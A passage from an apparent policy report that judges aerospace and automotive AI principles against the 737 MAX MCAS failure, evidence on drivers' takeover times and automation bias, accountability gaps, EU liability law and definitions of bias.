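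The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

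Pilots could override MCAS from the beginning. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, they could stop or reverse it at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it off, the crew had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

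*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of what Boeing knew. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so its judgements come from one party, but it is based largely on Boeing's internal documents and interviews with the company's managers.

#### What pilots were told

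On 30 March 2016, Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed to the deletion. House investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign. Boeing had described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in a 2014 presentation, but the pilots' unions at Southwest and American Airlines said their members learned of it only after the first crash.

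Boeing's engineers had raised the right concerns. In December 2015, one asked by email whether the MCAS implementation was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, staff discussed repeated activation and false sensor readings but concluded that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood piloting techniques. The project's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

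#### Four seconds assumed, more than ten observed

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and would respond within four seconds. This followed FAA guidance, but an international panel of regulators cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no studies that supported the guidance on pilots' reaction times.

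Boeing had contrary evidence from its own simulator. In November 2012, one test pilot, working with a colleague, dealt with the fault in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". The test showed that a trained test pilot could take much longer than the assumed time, but not how long airline crews would take after take-off, because it used a tightening turn, which is harsher than an ordinary climb. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic because some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

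The simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in service. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. Boeing left out the other effects of a false sensor reading, which were a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about speed and altitude.

Because Boeing assumed that the crew would prevent a catastrophe, it rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to rely on one sensor. The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures has no effect when a manufacturer makes that assumption.

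#### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar with a newly replaced sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem, and the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several alerts but did not mention the cutout switches.

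A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it with the switches on the control wheel until the last few activations, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, the reading from a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to about 75 degrees, an angle no airliner reaches in a normal take-off. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, according to flight recorder data. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that they later restored electric power, perhaps to correct the stabiliser with the motor. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

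Both crews noticed that something was pushing the nose down, but the other assumptions failed. Nobody had told them what MCAS was, several alarms sounded at once, and the force on the controls grew as the stabiliser moved. In simulator tests, Indonesian investigators found the control column too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. Poor maintenance also contributed, because a repair shop had set the Lion Air sensor wrongly and nobody caught the mistake. Pilots with more skill or luck might have survived, as one crew did, but the design relied on every crew responding that well.

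#### The repair

FAA (2020) describes what Boeing had to change before the MAX could fly again. MCAS now reads both sensors and can activate only once for each high-angle event. It also stops moving the stabiliser before the pilot loses the ability to control the aircraft with the column. The warning that the sensors disagree now works on every MAX, whereas before it worked only if the airline had bought a related option. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training.

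The FAA set a standard that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots can still override MCAS, but the proof that the aircraft is safe no longer relies on how quickly they act.

#### Which of today's principles would have caught it

Most of the companies' lists would not have applied to MCAS, because it contained no AI. The table shows whether the original design would have passed if they had applied.

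| Principle or advice | Result for the original MCAS |
|---|---|
| Airbus: people can override decisions when necessary | Passes, because of the switches |
| Airbus: people can understand the system's operation | Fails, if "people" includes the pilots |
| Boeing: human oversight | Impossible to judge without a definition |
| Bosch: people can change a decision at any time | Passes |
| US Department of Defense: people can disengage or deactivate the system | Passes |
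| Rolls-Royce, item 10: formal analysis of hazards | Passes, since Boeing carried one out |
| Rolls-Royce, item 18: a separate method checks some of the data | Probably fails, since MCAS did not compare the two sensors |
| AIA: handovers allow for awareness, response time and mental workload | Fails |

Boeing's MCAS flight-control software meets the requirements that a person be able to intervene, but not those about what the person knows and how long they need. This is easier to see in hindsight. A reviewer in 2016 would have had no reason to doubt the company's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and would have found the problem only by asking for measured reaction times.

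### How long people take

Researchers have measured reaction times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but prompt the driver to take over when they meet a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. That input marks the start of manual driving, but the driver may not yet have the car under control.

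One earlier analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, found an average of 1.14 seconds. The real-car drivers were probably faster in part because manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road. Traffic and distraction also affect takeover time. In one experiment, younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

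Liang and colleagues note that takeover times usually have a long tail, so a system designed around the average leaves some drivers without enough time. The size of that group can be estimated from a study they list, in which drivers were reading when asked to take over. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and older drivers 4.33 seconds, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.84 seconds.

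*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, gives a realistic warning time. Its simulated car travels at 100 km/h and asks the driver to take over seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before it would crash. Stopping takes about 48 metres at the braking rate used earlier, so a driver who can only brake must start within about 5.3 seconds. If takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for long-tailed data, about 15% of the younger readers and 25% of the older ones would start too late.

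This estimate is rough and may be too pessimistic, because the readers faced no immediate danger and had less reason to hurry. Simulator results can be too optimistic. The Delft volunteers knew the car would need them, went through nine takeovers, and got each request within a minute of handing over control. A driver who has sat through three quiet hours on a motorway may be much slower.

Liang and colleagues find that giving drivers more warning time than they need improves results up to a point, but too much makes them worse. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers propose adjusting the warning time to each situation by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. The car would then have to estimate the driver's state, which adds another function that can be wrong.

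### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An inspector who approves an AI's marks on a photograph may fail to overrule a mistake even without the time pressure of an imminent collision. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. An inspector who misses a crack because the software didn't mark it has made an error of omission.

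*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a way to measure errors of commission. Researchers ask for a person's own judgement, then show the AI's answer and count how often a correct judgement becomes a wrong one. The error rate depends on whether they divide by all the correct judgements or only by those the AI contradicted. If an inspector judges 200 photographs correctly, the software wrongly contradicts 40 of those judgements, and the inspector gives way on six, the rate is 3% by the first method and 15% by the second. The second rate is more useful for assessing how well human override works.

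The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Rejecting a mark in an inspection tool should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

The evidence for automation bias is mixed, especially among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that did not find the bias.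 *Stuck on Suggestions* cites conflicting findings on time pressure, with people relying on automation more when hurried in one study and less in another.

Training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. But they were volunteers answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, under no threat, and the researchers say they can't prove that military training caused the difference.

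Better software can make the person checking it less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software errs once in 100 photographs and the inspector catches half its mistakes. Five mistakes in 1,000 photographs get through. An improved version errs once in 1,000, and the inspector, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches one in ten. The new version is safer, with an average of 0.9 mistakes per 1,000 photographs getting through, but an engineer who assumed the inspector still caught half would expect only 0.5.

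People can also reject good advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with a wrong identification. A principle that guarantees only the power to override a machine protects people from the machine's mistakes but not from the operator's.

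### Handovers and tasks reserved for people

The Aerospace Industries Association gives the most practical advice in any of the industry's texts on handing control between person and machine. It calls the handover critical because the handover itself can fail. It says companies should choose explicitly who decides what, and whoever receives control must be able to handle the new task. Companies should consider situational awareness, response time and mental workload.

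The AIA gives no numbers for this, so an engineer would have to supply them. By the earlier rough estimate, a car would have to keep itself safe for about ten seconds for 99% of drivers who were reading to begin responding. If it can't, it needs a fallback that works without the driver, such as slowing down and stopping in its lane. An aircraft can't stop in flight. The AIA also suggests automatic shutdown when a system crosses an ethical threshold, which is sensible for a hiring tool but dangerous for a flight control function unless something else can fly the aircraft.

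Handing control back to the machine needs the same care. A pilot may return control to a runway finder when the aircraft is in a position that the system's training data didn't include. The AIA's wording covers this case because it applies to the machine as well as the person.

The AIA also advises companies to list tasks they will not allow AI to perform. Its examples are final go/no-go decisions for launches, override controls, the coordination of emergency responses, and ethical judgements in unforeseen situations.

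The launch decision is a good one to reserve for people, because those in charge have hours to consider it and can usually postpone if they are unsure. But in the last seconds before lift-off, a computer has to be able to stop the launch, because an engine fault develops faster than a person can react. A company could therefore let only people approve a launch, while allowing both people and computers to stop it.

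"Override controls" is less clear, because the AIA doesn't say whether AI must be unable to disable a person's override or must never overrule a person. Few engineers would object to the first requirement, but the second would rule out a learned version of the system that saves unconscious F-16 pilots.

Ethical judgements in unforeseen situations are the hardest to reserve for people, because an emergency may leave no time to ask anybody. Bosch's rule against trading some people's lives for others' offers one solution, which is to build a braking system that slows the car in its own lane and never chooses whom to swerve towards. Choosing that design is also an ethical judgement, and people can make it only before the car is on the road.

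## Accountability and what happens when a principle is broken

When engineers decide in advance how a car will brake in an emergency, the driver has no part in the decision, so somebody at the company must answer for it if the car brakes wrongly and someone dies. Several companies accept this in their accountability principles, but few state who will answer, to whom, and what the person receiving the answer can do if it is inadequate.

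### Who answers for a missed crack

Suppose AI software misses a crack in a turbine blade, an inspector approves the engine, and the blade breaks in flight, injuring a passenger.

*Responsibility* concerns whose job it was to prevent the failure. The inspector had to study the photograph, the tester had to try the software on cracks of that kind, and the airline had to keep to the inspection schedule. *Accountability* concerns who must now explain the failure to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator with the power to withdraw the company's approval. That may be an executive who never saw the photograph. *Legal liability* concerns who must compensate the passenger. In many countries the maker of a defective part has to pay even if everyone who worked on it was careful. *Traceability* provides the evidence through records of the photograph, the software version and the inspector's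 decision.

A company can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. It can keep perfect records but not let outsiders read them. Its insurer can pay the passenger in a private settlement, and then nobody has to explain what happened.

### What the companies accept

Airbus accepts the most responsibility. As a provider and deployer of AI, it takes responsibility for its systems' "function and consequences". "Provider" and "deployer" match the terms in the European Union's AI Act, in which a provider develops or sells a system and a deployer uses it. When an airline flies an Airbus aircraft, Airbus is the provider and the airline is the deployer, so the promise covers the design but not the airline's use of it. Airbus relies on transparent and explainable design to keep the promise, which would help an investigator find out what went wrong but would not oblige anyone at Airbus to answer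 for it. The promise also comes from the company as a whole, so an injured passenger can't tell which executive has to keep it.

Rolls-Royce divides accountability most clearly. Item 30 of its Aletheia Framework requires each project to identify a business owner and to state who has "ultimate accountability" for the AI's outcomes. Item 31 makes the developer and the tester jointly accountable for the algorithm, and both must state how they gained confidence in their own part of it. After the missed crack, the developer would explain the training, the tester would explain the trials, and the business owner would answer for the broken blade. However, a tester who shares the blame for a fault has a reason to play it down once the software is in use. The framework doesn't specify whom the owner answers to. It is probably a more senior manager, and the passenger may never learn the owner's name.

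Thales treats accountability as a technical explanation of a decision, which puts much of the duty on the machine. It borrows a requirement from the IEEE, an engineers' association, that an AI system provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". Few neural networks could do this, and one that did would face no consequences if the rationale was poor. A separate principle covers the responsibility of everyone who builds, sells or uses a system. For AI agents, Thales makes designers responsible for defining the need, the limits and the possible uses, and users responsible for controlling the conditions of use. After an accident, designers and users would probably disagree about whether the fault lay in the limits or the conditions of use.

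The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) largely equates accountability with obeying the law. Its definition has one advantage over the others, which is that somebody outside the company writes the law and can punish a breach. But it adds little to what companies must already do, and aviation authorities have not finished their rules for learned functions. Later in its paper, the AIA also recommends clear lines of responsibility for outcomes and an owner for each risk. It lists seven groups with a role in AI, from development teams to an ethics committee, and admits a "natural tension" between checking a system thoroughly and releasing it quickly. It leaves each company to decide which group prevails.

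Boeing leaves accountability out of its five principles, but in the article that lists them, its chief AI officer calls transparency and accountability "foundational values" and describes accountability as part of Boeing's competitive edge. The company assigns responsibility more firmly for aircraft. Its chief aerospace safety officer, Don Ruhmann, told Aerospace America in January 2026 that an aircraft programme's chief engineer is "the singular person responsible for the product integrity of an entire vehicle". That person also needs to know what they are approving, and the 737 MAX's chief engineer approved its flawed flight-control software without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

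Lockheed Martin's *Product Lifecycle, AI & Innovation* names two posts as the highest level of leadership responsible for the ethical use of AI: the chief engineer, who is also senior vice president of engineering and technology, and the senior vice president of ethics and enterprise assurance. Both review performance periodically. The goal published alongside the principles is to bring every new project into the AI Factory, the company's platform for building and running AI. A project could meet that goal and still break the principles, although a common platform probably makes breaches easier to find.

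### Six parts of accountability

Outsiders could hold a company to its principles if six arrangements were in place. A named owner would answer for the software that missed the crack. An outside auditor, whose promotion didn't depend on the company, would have examined the software beforehand. Public reporting of the incident would let other airlines look for the same fault. A complaint route would let the passenger, or an inspector with doubts, reach someone who has to reply. A remedy would compensate the passenger or correct a wrong decision. Whoever broke the principle would face a consequence, such as a cancelled release or a disciplinary case.

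The table shows which of these six parts appear in the companies' public texts. "Yes" means that the text on AI includes the arrangement, and "partly" means that it covers only some cases or only suggests the arrangement. "General" means that the company has the arrangement for its wider business but does not tie it to its AI principles. Continental has no row because it calls its code non-binding, although the code gives each AI system an owner.

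| Text | Named owner | Outside auditor | Public reporting of incidents | Route for complaints | Remedy for those harmed | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, six principles | partly | no | no | general | no | no |
| Boeing, five principles | general | general | no | general | no | no |
| Thales, Charter | no | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| Thales, 2026 paper | partly | partly | no | no | no | no |
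| Rolls-Royce, Aletheia 2.0 | yes | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Bosch, code | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Aerospace Industries Association, *AI Flight Plan* | yes | partly | no | partly | no | partly |
| Lockheed Martin | yes | no | no | general | no | general |
| Northrop Grumman | general | no | no | general | no | no |

Only four of the 54 cells contain a "yes", and three of those concern the owner. The column for public reporting is empty because no company commits, in its text on AI, to telling the public when its AI goes wrong.

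Thales comes closest to having an outside auditor, because it submits all its biometric algorithms, which identify people by their faces or fingerprints, to NIST, the US government's standards institute. Its Charter doesn't promise this for its other AI, such as flight management. The AIA recommends regular ethical audits but doesn't ask for an outside auditor. Northrop Grumman promises "auditable" AI but doesn't name an auditor. It has also partnered with Credo AI, according to Ethisphere's *Delivering the Promise of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Credo AI supplies tools for governing AI, so it isn't an independent judge of how well Northrop Grumman uses them.

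Bosch's appeal against delegated decisions is the only complaint route designed for AI. Thales's Charter gives a similar example, in which a border officer can take over from a passport gate and make the final decision. Other companies rely on general ethics lines. Airbus opens its line to anybody connected with its business, and Boeing's *Ethics and Compliance* describes one that the public can call at any hour. Northrop Grumman's *Corporate Responsibility* offers a confidential line. A rejected job applicant could use such a line, but only after finding out that AI was involved.

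Rolls-Royce gets a "partly" for remedy because item 25 calls for systems in which a person's data can be corrected or deleted on request, though this would not help the injured passenger.

The principles are weakest on consequences. The AIA suggests automatic shutdown, which stops the machine but has no consequences for its designers. Lockheed Martin's ethics policy holds employees accountable for their conduct in general. Boeing's threat of dismissal applies to employees who retaliate against a colleague for raising a concern. Northrop Grumman has a chief of responsible technology, Amanda Muller, whose job includes shaping AI policy, according to GovConWire's *Amanda Muller Promoted to Northrop Chief of Responsible Technology*. The company's principles page mentions neither her post nor what happens to a project that fails.

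Rolls-Royce is the most candid about the limits of its approach, stating that its framework assumes "positive intent", some safety awareness, and a builder who already has a clear explanation of why the AI is ethical. The framework accepts anything from a paragraph of prose to a code library as evidence, and advises organisations without an IT expert to do what they can and explain the gaps, so a small company can use it. But accountability matters most when someone is hiding a fault or rushing to meet a deadline, and a checklist that assumes good faith or is filled in superficially offers little protection then.

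Harsh penalties would discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. An engineer who expects to lose their job over a mislabelled photograph will keep quiet about it. Aviation depends on such reports, so European rules on reporting aviation incidents protect people who make honest mistakes, but not those guilty of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Companies could apply the same distinction to AI by punishing concealment and skipped checks, and learning from honest errors instead of punishing them.

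### The nearest person takes the blame

Even when a company has clear owners, the blame may fall on someone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had limited control. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers. She developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

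On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, the only person in the car, was looking down shortly before the impact.

Many people had made decisions that contributed to the crash. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. When the system recognised an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited one second because Uber had programmed a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which prevented 17 of 20 versions of the crash in Volvo's simulations. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

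Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted by her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and poor supervision of drivers. The criminal case dealt with her inattention, which was easy to describe to a court, and left out a dozen design and staffing decisions spread among many employees.

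Human oversight can also expose aircraft engine inspectors to unfair blame. If software shortens inspections and is nearly always right, an inspector will eventually sign for an engine with a crack they had little chance of finding in the time left. An investigator will see that signature first. Rolls-Royce's business owner could be a safeguard if the owner answers for the time allowed for inspections as well as for the software.

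### What product liability law supplies

Courts can give passengers the remedy that the principles leave out. A passenger usually claims from the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, the airline cannot contest its liability for proven damages up to a little over $200,000. The airline or the passenger may also make a claim against the manufacturer.

The European Union adopted a new directive on product liability claims against manufacturers in 2024, replacing one from 1985. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now explicitly counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

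Proving a defect in a neural network would still be beyond most passengers, so the directive shifts part of the burden:

1. The passenger presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the accident report and the inspection date.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results, logs and the version of the model.
3. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules, the court presumes that it was defective.
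4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the passenger shows that they are likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under this procedure, keeping a promise of traceability can save a manufacturer money, because it can defend itself with good records and may lose if it can't produce them. The directive also weakens the crumple zone, at least financially, because the manufacturer still owes the passenger full compensation if a defect and an inspector's mistake together caused the harm.

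Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when they sold the product. This defence may cover hidden faults in a learned function more often than faults in a badly cast blade, though a country can choose not to allow it. A court can also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety, so companies must take that learning into account.

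The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not by itself grounds for a claim, so the directive does not support the principles of fairness and privacy. It also has little effect on existing fleets, because an airliner sold in 2025 may fly until 2055 under the older rules unless a substantial modification makes it legally a new product.

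American weapons makers have an additional legal defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any danger that it knew about and the government didn't. Courts may struggle to apply this test to a learned function, for which the training data take the place of a written specification. An official who approved the data has not necessarily approved what the function learned from them.

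### The AI Act and its exception for aircraft and vehicles

The European Union's AI Act imposes heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. They must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents to the authorities. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a regulator.

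The EU AI Act puts aircraft and road vehicles on a separate list, with ships and trains, because each already had its own approval system. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in these products. Instead, when the European Commission writes new rules for aviation and vehicles, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements on matters such as data, records, robustness and oversight. This is why EASA has been drafting its own proposals. The Act's fines and incident reporting system do not carry over. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

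An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and kept the separate treatment of aircraft and vehicles. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it also postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An aircraft maker's recruitment software will therefore face the Act's full set of duties from December 2027, while the software that helps land its aircraft will not. Aviation law imposes many of the duties that the exception removes. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer must tell the FAA about certain failures and defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. European manufacturers generally have 72 hours to report safety incidents. Carmakers must recall vehicles with dangerous defects, and the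 Commission can fine them up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the approval rules.

Aviation's defect-reporting systems developed around parts that break. A runway-detection system trained without images of snow can misplace the centreline even though nothing in it has broken, so somebody has to recognise the wrong answer as a reportable defect. Reports go to the regulator, and European authorities keep many of them confidential to encourage frankness, so the public may learn of a fault only if an investigator publishes an accident report.

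### When the regulator's examiners work for the manufacturer

Most of the companies' principles lack outside examination, which is supposed to be aviation's great strength. But the FAA doesn't have the staff to check every drawing and test, so it authorises some manufacturers, including Boeing, to have their own employees make findings of compliance on its behalf. These employees represent the regulator but are paid by the company whose work they judge.

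After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made it unlawful for managers at large aircraft makers to harass or interfere with employees who do delegated work for the FAA, and required a review by outside experts. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and other staff, and some delegated employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect people from retaliation.

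According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), delegated employees now report to engineering leaders with certification experience. An ombudsperson supports them and reports twice a year to a board committee. In an external survey in 2024, 8.9% said they had perceived interference during the previous 12 months, down from 13.9% in 2022 and 12.1% in 2023.

The 8.9% figure is an improvement, but it is still not small. Boeing sent the survey to more than 900 employees and 67% replied, so 8.9% is about 54 people. The 300 or so who did not reply may include some who were afraid to. Reports through Speak Up, the company's channel for safety and quality concerns, rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024, and Boeing says they reached nearly four times the 2023 level by 2025. The company attributes the rise to growing trust, which is plausible, but more problems would also produce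 more reports.

AI may make the FAA more dependent on the manufacturers' employees to whom it delegates work. A manufacturer's own specialists will know the training data far better than a government engineer, and evidence about a learned function relies more on judgement than a strength test on a wing does. It is easier to pressure an employee into dropping a doubt about whether the data include enough snow than into ignoring a measurement.

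### Whether codes of ethics change conduct

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical statements about AI, and that they were converging on principles much like those of medicine. He argued that medicine's principles work because of supporting conditions, four of which AI development lacks: common aims with a duty to put the patient first, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. People who agree on a word such as "fairness" may also disagree deeply about what it requires.

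An experiment published in 2018 tested whether a code of ethics affects individual decisions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical choices at work. They explicitly told one group to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. That group's answers did not differ observably from those of a control group.

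The experiment makes it hard to believe that reading a code greatly changes what people do, but it doesn't prove that codes are useless. Participants answered hypothetical questions, with no deadline and no manager or colleague watching. If each of the two groups had 84 people, the study would often have missed a change of less than about 20 percentage points in the answers to any one scenario.

Studies of business codes in general have found more varied results. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 such studies in 2008. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no effect, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that a code could do harm. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined decades of research on unethical choices at work. Having a code made no detectable difference once they allowed for other features of the organisation, but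 people made fewer unethical choices where a code was enforced. That evidence is largely correlational, and the link may exist because honest companies are more likely to enforce their codes.

Two studies from 2023 suggest why good intentions may not lead to action. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers about their ethical concerns, which included military uses of their work, and interviewed 21. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to do anything about it, and worries about their jobs and the company's incentives held them back. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring AI ethics into technology companies. They found that product launches took priority, that ethics was hard to express in the metrics managers used, and that frequent reorganisations broke up useful working relationships. People who raised concerns did so at personal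 risk.

Concrete documents may work better than stated values at getting people to raise ethical issues. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd asked 23 people to solve a machine learning problem using a deliberately troubling dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet describing where the data came from. Those with the datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. The study was small and measured what people said, not what they would release. Even so, it supports Rolls-Royce's approach of requiring evidence on each item over Boeing's list of five words.

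### The manufacturers' reply

An aircraft maker can fairly object that Mittelstadt was describing software firms. Aerospace has long professional traditions, tested methods for conventional systems, and regulators who can stop sales. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the type to 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025, a larger penalty than any ethics committee could impose. On this view, the companies' principles can be short because other people enforce safety.

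The reply is strong for certified products and for harms that regulators already recognise, but much weaker for AI that no certifier examines, such as recruitment tools, office assistants and perhaps hangar inspection software. It also doesn't cover every principle. The FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft, but it has no comparable power over one whose maker breaks a promise about sustainability or explanation. Learned functions also lack proven methods, one of Mittelstadt's four supports, because the standards are unfinished.

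Ordinary consumer law could enforce a principle as a public promise. In the European Union, a trader misleads consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it claims to follow, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The rule protects consumers, so it matters more to a car-parts supplier whose brand drivers know than to a company that sells only to airlines. It also gives companies a reason to keep their principles vague. Continental "aspires" to its guidelines and Airbus states that it believes in fairness, so a court would find it hard to determine when either had broken a commitment.

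## Bias and unequal performance between groups of people

Courts would struggle to enforce even a firm promise of fairness, because the companies seldom explain what would make a machine unfair. They usually write about bias instead, a word that statisticians, lawyers and data scientists each define differently.

### One word with three meanings

A runway-detection system that always errs a metre to the left is biased in the statistical sense, but it is not unfair to anyone, because the error affects everyone on board equally.

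In law, bias means putting a group of people at a disadvantage. Suppose a passport gate wrongly rejects 1% of all travellers but 5% of those over 70. Its maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, even though the gate would wrongly send older travellers to an officer five times as often as the average passenger.

Data scientists sometimes create bias on purpose because the faults they want to find are rare. If one turbine blade in 1,000 is cracked, software that always answers "no crack" is right 99.9% of the time. Engineers therefore train it on far more cracked blades than an inspector would ever see. Rolls-Royce allows for this in item 15 of its Aletheia Framework. A team must state how it has kept "unintentional or unethical biases" out of its training data, but a system that looks for anomalies "may need a deliberate bias". The general rule printed beside the item is that AI must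 be free from bias. Read literally, that would rule out a crack finder trained this way.

Deliberate over-sampling also has a side effect that engineers have to correct. If half the training photographs show cracks, the software learns that cracks are common, and it will be far too confident in service. The correction, assuming the software's confidence was accurate for the training mix, is

true odds = stated odds × (odds of a crack in service ÷ odds of a crack in training)

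Suppose the software reports a crack with 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1. Half the blades in its training data were cracked, but only one in 1,000 is cracked in service. Correcting for this difference gives odds of 99 to 999, so the chance that the blade is cracked is only about 9%. Without the correction, the deliberate bias in the training data becomes a statistical error, and inspectors will learn to ignore software that is wrong ten times out of eleven when it reports 99% confidence.

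Most of the companies have unfair treatment in mind when they write about bias or fairness.

| Company or body | What it promises | Meaning of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Fairness, one of its six principles | Unfair treatment |
| Thales | A commitment on discriminatory bias | Unfair treatment |
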